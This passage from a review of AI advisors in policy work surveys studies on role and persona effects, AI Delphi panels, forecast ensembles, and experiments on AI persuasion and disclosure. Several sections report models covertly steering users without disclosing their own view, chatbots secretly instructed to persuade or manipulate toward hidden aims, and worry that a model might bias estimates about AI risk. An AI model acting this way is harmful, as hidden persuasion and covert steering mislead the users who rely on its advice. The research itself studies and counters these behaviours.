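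### Arguing a side and giving advice

Changing the task can matter as much as changing the client. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues gave six models 220 contested questions on subjects such as public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it either to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned towards one side think the question through.

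Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant the reply favoured the side the tested model had chosen. Let x be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and y the score when the user leans the other way. The influence of the model's own position is (x + y)/2, and the influence of the user's position is (x − y)/2.

Suppose a model opposes cancelling student debt. If it scores +3 with a user who agrees and −1 with a user who disagrees, its own position has an influence of 1 and the user's has an influence of 2. Scores of +4 and −4 would mean it followed the user completely. Grok 4.6 scored +4 with both users on this question, so only its own position affected its score.

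When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued either side almost equally well. The influence of the requested side averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the influence of the model's own side was close to zero. The models behaved very differently when asked to help someone think. These are the results for public policy:

| Model | Influence of its own position | Influence of the user's position | Replies with no verdict |
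|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Two people with opposite views could therefore consult Ministral and both become more confident, while Grok would often push them towards the same conclusion. Claude and Muse would usually leave the decision to them. When the researchers rewrote the question so that the user had to make the decision personally, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average, while the model's influence stayed about the same.

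In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly, the model did not mention a view of its own. Claude disclosed a view in 42% of such replies and Muse in none. Replies were one-sidedly critical more often when the user disagreed with the model's chosen side (46%) than when the user agreed (16%).

Pushing two users towards the same answer, which Pradhan and colleagues call covert steering, is sometimes good advice. When asked whether to stand in the aisle while a plane was still taxiing, Claude advised against it whichever way the user leaned, noting that the seatbelt sign was on. On a factual question like this, an agency should want the AI to ignore the user's preference. The complaint is much stronger for student debt, where reasonable people disagree about values and the user can't see whose values are shaping the advice.

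The researchers also used a simple classifier on the internal activity of the three open-weight models. It could identify whether a model agreed with the position in the prompt, both when the model was arguing a side and when it was advising. Shifting that activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the models but left the requested arguments almost unchanged.

This is some evidence that a model can argue a side without adopting it. It fits what Sturgeon and colleagues found when models played historical figures. But the classifier may partly detect how closely the model follows its usual assistant role, and the strongest push made about half of Ministral's replies unreadable.

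### Environmental attitudes

Public authorities may also want to know whether a model's own leanings affect its environmental advice. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models with questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. With no assigned role, 19 scored higher than the average German on both environmental concern and beliefs about environmental problems.

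The researchers then tested three models with six roles, including the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation and an employee of an environmental campaign group. They assigned each role either to the model ("You are the CFO") or to the user ("I am the CFO"). The table shows how far the answers moved on average from those given without a role. The distance combines the two attitude scales, each from 0 to 10.

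| Model | Role given to the model | Role given to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

The campaign group role raised scores in all three models, and the role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower them. Giving the role to the user reduced the shift by 42% in GPT-5.2 and 20% in Grok, but increased it by 15% in Claude. The same remedy worked much better for short sellers in the company report experiment, so it seems less dependable for questions about values.

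The attitude scores mix questions where a role can reasonably change the answer with others where it shouldn't. One question asks whether failing to meet Germany's climate targets makes the respondent angry, and a model told to answer as a finance chief can only imitate how a finance chief would respond. Another asks whether people greatly exaggerate the consequences of climate change, which is closer to a factual claim. Kunkel and colleagues report only the combined scores for roles, so their results don't show how much of the shift came from changes in factual judgments.

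### The story around the task

The setting of a task can influence a model more than the personality in its prompt. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same stages, types of action and resource limits. The games were about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough".

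The researchers measured how often the models read documents, talked to characters and ran tests. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these choices as the persona did. Models talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story.

These habits did not always help. Reading more was associated with greater success in the computer story, but in two of the three models, talking more was associated with less success in the medical story. The same was true of running more tests in the crime story. Wang and colleagues think the models learned stereotypes from their training text, where doctors consult people and detectives examine evidence.

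The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers compared. They deliberately used personality descriptions instead of jobs or explicit instructions, so a role with a stake in the outcome, such as short seller, might have a larger effect relative to the story. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o.

For the poultry rule, the finding matters if the agency asks a model to gather the evidence. A request to "investigate an outbreak" might lead the model to consult people, while a request to "audit a programme" might lead it to read documents. The wording could then determine whether the two foreign studies enter the file.

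Concrete instructions may help. Personas that named an action, such as a preference for learning through conversation, influenced behaviour more consistently across the games. Removing such words from one persona while keeping its general meaning reduced its consistency by 95%. "Read both foreign studies before answering" is therefore probably better than "be thorough".

### What forced-choice tests can show

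Most of the tests in this section made models choose from a fixed list. This lets researchers change one detail, such as a client's name or a sentence's wording, and compare thousands of answers. The comparison can show clearly that the detail matters, but the list itself also affects the result.

Jensen and colleagues checked the answer choices in their nuclear scenarios by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed conditional cooperation. The original test had forced such answers into "cooperate" or "do not cooperate", so a small change in the scenario could look like a complete change of policy.

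Adding a middle option can also have a large effect. In the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time when the only alternative was not using it. When it could also recommend a threat, it usually did. The order of the options matters as well. In the nuclear benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second-listed arms control option 65% of the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options so that this bias would not distort their comparisons.

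A forced choice may also reveal a position that a model would never state in ordinary advice. When Pradhan and colleagues made Muse choose, it took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude. Yet when users asked for help thinking through those questions, both models usually gave no verdict, and Muse did not state its own view in any of 282 replies. Judging the two advisors by their forced choices would therefore exaggerate how differently they respond to such requests.

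Real foreign-policy advice involves negotiation, missing information and conflicting goals. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that single questions and multiple-choice tests can mislead when people treat them as measures of overall diplomatic judgment, but that they are still useful for testing narrow parts of the work. The paper's screen of almost 80,000 records found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign-policy tasks.

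A forced-choice test would be more informative if it included what the client stands to gain and lose, as in the example of the two regions considering the poultry rule. The test would then have a correct answer for a client who cares only about expected money, so researchers could measure errors as well as changes in the answers.

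## Panels of AI models with assigned expert roles

A Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Some researchers therefore build the panel from AI models. They usually run one model several times and assign it a different expert role each time, hoping to imitate the varied knowledge of a human panel. A poultry vet, a statistician and a food inspector know different things about salmonella, so each can catch mistakes that the others miss. But a single model assigned all three roles has the same training each time, so the roles may affect the wording of its answers more than the knowledge behind them.

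Early AI panels forecast the future of work and looked for risks in nuclear reactors. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used an all-AI Delphi to put probabilities on parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their example shows that such a panel would need to be very accurate. In a fragment with seven components that all had to hold, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If each component's probability were one percentage point lower, confidence in the whole would fall to about 89%.

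### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested AI panels much more thoroughly. For questions about cyberattacks, they wrote five personas: a defensive security specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona had a background and a way of approaching problems. For example, the engineer was to reason from technical details, and the analyst from attackers' past behavior.

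The procedure follows the Delphi method, with an AI mediator in place of a human facilitator. Each panelist separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The mediator summarises the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower values, but does not recommend an answer. The panelists then revise or confirm their estimates. The researchers combine these using the mean for most single numbers, and the median where a few very large answers could distort the mean.

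Running a panel on ten questions about ransomware, at five levels of AI capability, took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

### Tests against known success rates

Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, and other researchers' measurements of how often various AI systems succeed on them. They removed one system's success rate, showed the panel the other rates with descriptions of the systems, and asked for the missing rate.

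The correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, where 1 is a perfect match. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the mean of the other systems.

On one benchmark, BountyBench, the correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 overstates the panels' skill, because most systems fixed security flaws far more often than they found them. A panel could therefore do fairly well just by telling the two types of task apart. Guessing the average for each type gave a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

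When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. An uninformed guesser would also get a negative correlation, because removing a high success rate lowers the average of those that remain. Guesses near that average therefore tend to be lower when the removed rate is higher. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing only the benchmark hardly helped.

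The panels relied on knowledge of which AI systems are strong rather than simply remembering the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench rates without showing them any other rates, the errors were about three to four times as large.

These tests used a single round and gave every panelist a persona, so they provide little evidence about the value of roles or mediation. They show that the models can place a familiar system among similar ones. A food safety agency's panel would face a harder task, because the agency has no list of twenty similar vaccination rules with known results.

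The panelists' ranges were also less reliable than their estimates. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers did not ask for a fixed level of confidence, and they warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

### Comparison with three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three elicitations that had used human experts, including the malware study by Murray and colleagues. That study had divided its experts into two panels, whose estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points across five questions. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of the higher human panel by only 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel's by 12.8.

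Matching one human panel is weak evidence of accuracy when the other panel disagrees. GPT-5.1's panel must have differed from the lower human panel by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0). The human panels were also tiny, with only seven people answering every question.

The ransomware questions came from a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in which nine experts estimated how access to AI would change ten quantities, such as the probability that each step of an attack succeeds. The AI panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on counts. For the number of criminal groups, which had a baseline of 10, the human median for the most capable AI was 30. GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

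In the remaining study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' figure of 120. For 2300, their medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

A human panel's answers become dated, but an agency can rerun an AI panel whenever new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements from after 2018 to the prompt, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A fall was reasonable because the measurements showed ice loss close to its earlier trend. But the measurements covered six years at most, and the model had probably seen some of them in training, so part of the fall may have come from anchoring on the figures in the prompt. The researchers do not claim that the size of the fall was right.

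### How much the roles changed the estimates

The ransomware questions also allowed Lorenz and Fritz to compare the effect of the persona with the effect of the underlying model.

| What differed | Average difference, first round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (same model) | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model (same persona) | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model had twice as much effect as changing the persona in the first round, and about nine times as much after mediation. Some of the 2.4 points may be ordinary variation between runs. A panel of five identical prompts would measure that variation. The comparison after mediation is hard to interpret because each panel had its own mediator. GPT-5.1's panelists never saw Opus 4.1's answers, so mediation was unlikely to narrow the gap between the models.

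On the malware questions, the researchers replaced the five specialists with five uniform superforecasters. The panel's estimates moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, which is small compared with the 16.6-point difference between the human panels. This fits the earlier finding that expert titles rarely make a single model more accurate. The true probabilities are unknown, so the experiment can't show which set of personas was more accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a study in which expert personas improved models' output.

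The assigned roles were more apparent in the explanations than in the estimates. GPT-5.1 mentioned its assigned role or background in 19% of its explanations and Opus 4.1 in 10%, while the human experts never mentioned theirs. Lorenz and Fritz had another model label the types of reasoning in 1,862 human and AI explanations. These labels accounted for only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained. Explanations that sound different may therefore not reflect different judgments.

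All these personas were expertise roles, so the small differences don't show that interest roles would also have little effect. A panel with a consultant for the vaccine maker and one for the farmers might disagree much more, though the disagreement would come from the panelists' interests rather than their expertise.

### Why agreement among personas is weak evidence

Averaging several forecasts helps only when the forecasts differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relationship for a simple average:

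Group's squared error = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the group's mean. Suppose two forecasters give the poultry rule a 50% and a 90% chance of working, and it works. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 20 percentage points from the mean of 70%, so the diversity is 0.20², or 0.04. The group's squared error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which equals (0.70 − 1)².

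If both forecasters had said 70%, the diversity would have been zero and the group would have done exactly as well as either member alone. Personas on one model come close to this. Suppose five personas give forecasts of 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, which is about as far apart as Lorenz and Fritz's personas were in the first round. Their diversity is only 0.0002. If the rule fails, the average member's squared error is 0.4902 and the group's is 0.4900, so averaging barely reduces the error.

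Agreement is good evidence when the forecasters could easily have disagreed. If five vets with different training and data all estimate a probability of about 70%, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Five personas on one model would probably agree even if the model were badly wrong, because they share its mistakes. After mediation, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because they have read a summary of one another's answers. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by disagreement between different models.

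An agency won't necessarily get better forecasts by making its panelists disagree. Forecasts of 50% and 90% give the same group error as two forecasts of 70%, because the mean is the same. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) warns that the equation cannot show that more diversity causes more accuracy. Changing the forecasts to increase diversity also changes the members' average error. Telling the compliance officer to be gloomy and the engineer to be hopeful would spread out their answers without giving either any new knowledge. A useful panel needs members who make different errors, which is harder to arrange than different opinions.

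### Panels that mix models

Using several models is one way to get different errors. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting firm Mantic tested four general-purpose models and one they had trained for forecasting on 113 questions. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model.

The best team combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the other models'. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

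The limit of three forecasts per model ruled out any team built from a single model. The researchers also chose the best team using the same questions they used to score it, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

A larger comparison also suggests that combining forecasts can make up for weaker members. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 AI forecasters, each a combination of a model, a prompt and a set of information, and divided them into 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so finding a good pair afterwards is easier than choosing one in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

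A panel of different models can still forecast poorly if none of them has much information about the question. Douven asked 15 models without web access to forecast 94 events that were settled after the models' training data ended. The simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. A weighted combination, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25.

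The weights in that combination correlated more strongly with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) than with its individual accuracy (−0.08). This supports combining models that make different errors, but with only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

### Discussion between models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion among models improves on averaging their forecasts. Groups of three models forecast 202 events. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. The models had no assigned expert roles. Each made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then forecast again.

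The researchers scored each group's median forecast with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
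| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved the mixed groups' scores by about 4%, while the copies did slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

The mixed groups were ahead before any discussion, by 0.024 when all the models had the same information and by 0.042 when they did not. Using different models therefore seems to have helped at least as much as discussion. The experiment can't show whether discussion helps models pool their knowledge, because the background information did not improve their forecasts.

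Murray and colleagues had a similar experience with personas on one model when they built an AI panel for their cyber-risk study. In early trials, a second round did not significantly change the quality of the estimates, so they used only one round.

### A ransom question that most panelists misread

Mediation can also spread a mistake. One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. The background sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay. The intended answer was the average when victims pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. But the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing, which is 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000.

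Four of the five panelists on GPT-5.1 and four of the five on Opus 4.1 started from $165,000. A risk model that then applied the payment rate as a separate step would count the rate twice and put the expected ransom at $49,500 instead of $165,000. Using five roles and two models did not prevent this problem, because it came from the question.

In both panels, the defensive security specialist was the only expert to use the intended figure. In the Opus 4.1 panel, it first estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The specialist called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the specialist kept its answer and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

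In the Great Barrier Reef trial, discussion helped a human group correct an extreme answer that was wrong, whereas here the extreme answer was right. Panelists can't tell these cases apart from a summary that reports only how far an estimate is from the mean, so they need to know why the estimates differ.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working text a model writes before its answer. The calculation never appeared in Opus 4.1's written explanations, so someone who checked only those would have missed it. Lorenz and Fritz also had human answers for comparison, which an agency using only an AI panel would lack.

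After the question was reworded to make clear that the amount was conditional on payment, every panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median was within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's median rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, much as it had on the counts, so the original wording did not explain all of the disagreement.

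People misread questions too. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who did so in the malware study. The advantage of an AI panel is that an agency can correct the question and ask again within minutes, though it still has to notice that something is wrong.

### Use in risk models

SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray's cyber-risk studies, has made the clearest documented use of such panels. It wanted to model nine kinds of attack, but a human expert had to give 50 estimates for just one of them, and only nine of the 43 experts it approached agreed to take part. SaferAI therefore used five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the estimates for all nine kinds of attack, and a cybersecurity expert checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues also include an AI panel alongside a human one in their general method for estimating AI risks.

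In the ransomware scenario, the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their other quantities were up to 70% lower. Since $165,000 is also 70% lower than $550,000, the same misreading may have contributed, though this could be a coincidence.

Gaps like these compound because a risk model multiplies its estimates. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each half of another panel's, its total is an eighth as large. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the personas' did, in places more than ten times as large.

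The personas were also inconsistent. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. In two of the nine models, their estimates implied that the AI of the time reduced the expected damage, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original data and left out some of the rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

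Jackson and colleagues report interest and concern among 22 experts at a workshop on AI risk modelling. They note that policymakers may trust human experts more, even when AI estimates are equally accurate. They also warn of circularity when AI models estimate the risks of AI, because a more capable model might bias its answers about systems like itself. The circularity concern does not apply to a poultry rule, but the lack of validation does. There seems to be no published case of a government agency basing a decision on a panel of AI personas.

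## Experiments on people who receive advice from AI in different roles

An AI advisor's role matters to an agency only if it changes what the agency decides. An official who knows the subject well might ignore a slanted estimate, while one who trusts the advisor too much might accept even a neutral advisor's mistakes. Some experiments on this question vary the kind of help the AI gives, while others assign it a side to argue or tell people about its aims.

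### Recommending, analysing or objecting

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person chose a category, got help from an AI and then chose again. As a recommender, the AI named the category it rated most likely and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it showed evidence for and against every category and marked two as plausible. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's choice, even when it agreed with that choice, and suggested an alternative.

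People working alone got about 80% of the items right. The researchers gave some participants an AI that was right 90% of the time and others one that was right 65% of the time, and told each participant which one they had.

| Measure | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, though significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
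| Errors when the AI was wrong | Fewer with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Most with the recommender |
| Errors when the AI was right | Fewest with the recommender | Most with the devil's advocate |

A recommendation is easy to copy, so it helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. Someone with 80% accuracy would rise to 90% by always copying the better AI and drop to 65% by always copying the worse one. The analyser makes copying harder but still passes on some of the AI's information.

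The details are less certain than this general pattern. Each of the six groups had just over 20 people, and the better AI was wrong about only two of the 20 news stories, so the results for its errors come from just those two. The AIs were simple text classifiers that highlighted words, whereas a modern chatbot can argue much more persuasively. An agency also rarely knows whether its AI advisor judges untried rules better than its staff do, so it can't easily choose a role based on accuracy.

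### An AI devil's advocate in group decisions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, added a second AI to group discussions to question the first. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three. For each case, a group read the profile of a real criminal defendant, saw an AI model's prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, discussed the case and voted.

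The researchers deliberately trained the prediction model on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. The model predicted correctly for 37.5% of the profiles of this kind and 62.5% of the others. In most groups, a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 challenged either the model's prediction or the group's initial majority view. The devil's advocate either asked three short questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

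Of the four versions, only the devil's advocate that challenged the AI's prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points at most. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047), and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four versions. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants the prediction model had been trained on. This devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following the model's mistakes, which is what an agency would most want it to do.

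Challenging the majority had no clear benefit. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the AI's arguments may not have been convincing enough, just as people who play devil's advocate are less persuasive than sincere dissenters. The AI sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts missing from the profile, and some groups stopped listening to it.

Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate talked more, but their members rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions. An agency that used a satisfaction survey to judge a devil's advocate might therefore drop the version that worked best.

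Later research studied groups in which some members have more power than others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said the AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted that it was worth the mental effort if the decision stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) used GPT-4o and also let the minority member send it private arguments to pass on anonymously. Relaying these arguments often made minority members feel less safe and less satisfied, whereas counterarguments that the AI generated itself improved the atmosphere.

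Those findings concern how people experienced the discussion and don't show that a newer model makes groups more accurate. Newer prompts do address some of the complaints about GPT-3.5. For example, the devil's advocate prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs the model to argue for a rival job candidate in at most 75 words and not to invent facts about the candidates.

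### Trust that does not depend on accuracy

Expert titles rarely make a model more accurate, so a title that made people trust it more would do harm. There seems to be no published experiment that gives people identical AI advice with and without an "expert" label. Related research suggests that such a label would probably raise trust. People rely more on messages from sources described as credible, and on computer systems described as more accurate, according to earlier experiments reviewed by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

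Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers measured how often the AI persuaded participants in the last conversation.

| Feedback after each conversation | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
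|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to trust the better advisor more. The wrong advisor even had a higher success rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. People usually started with high trust and lost it only after seeing evidence of mistakes. The questions were so difficult that participants in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so experts might notice bad advice sooner. But the agency considering the poultry rule would be in nearly the same position as people who got no feedback, because it would wait two years to learn whether one forecast was any good.

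People may prefer an advisor that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it. A later correction reversed the effect on belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

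### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden role in everyday use. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but to raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

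The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and never did so with 40% of its users, even though the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

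Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Adjusting for people who never encountered the argument only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as people with few openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark apparently persuades people much less than a full discussion does.

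These results are reassuring about a general chatbot that slips in opinions, but much less so about an advisor with an undisclosed client. When an official asks whether the poultry rule will work, the whole answer is about the rule, so the advisor does not have to wait for a chance to bring it up or limit its argument to a sentence or two.

A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give either a more positive view of it or a balanced one. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of the covert argument on basic income, and about half that of the open conversation. The topics and comparison groups differed,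 so these ratios are only rough.

The 21-point result shouldn't be applied directly to advisors either. It comes from a chatbot meant to persuade people about a policy they had not thought much about, and it measures support rather than a probability estimate. But such large effects are not unusual. In experiments with 6,923 people, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, which an advisor can also do with one-sided information.

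The aims a model is assigned may influence people more than the opinions it already has. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models steered towards a political position moved voters by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the same models had no detectable effect in natural conversation. Pradhan and colleagues showed that models often give advice that leans towards the models' own opinions, but the study scored the text of the advice and did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

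### Does disclosing the role help?

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure helps people resist persuasion. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and others saw the label along with the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim.

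The label alone made no meaningful difference, which is unsurprising because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the aim and instructions halved the shift in attitudes, from 12.6 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3.

| Experiment | What people learned | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | None detected |
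| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can be told to persuade and may be selective | 46% |
| Smith and colleagues | Which replies were manipulative, and the hidden aim behind them | 78% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data favours the opposing party | 28% |

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning and, in one of their two experiments, also told some people which side the AI would argue. Naming the side had no detectable extra benefit, but these chatbots argued openly enough that people could probably work it out themselves. Bias would be harder to notice in an advisor that only leaves out one of the two foreign poultry studies, so naming its client might help more.

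Warnings during the conversation reduced the AI's influence the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. For about half of them, the screen flagged manipulative replies and explained what the AI was trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the others. Their opinion of the AI's ethics fell more than their intention to follow its advice, so some people may act on advice from a source they distrust.

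### A smaller shift is not always a better judgment

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice was meant to mislead or persuade people, so the researchers counted any reduction in its influence as a success. An agency wants its officials to remove the effect of the AI's role and keep the useful evidence, which is harder.

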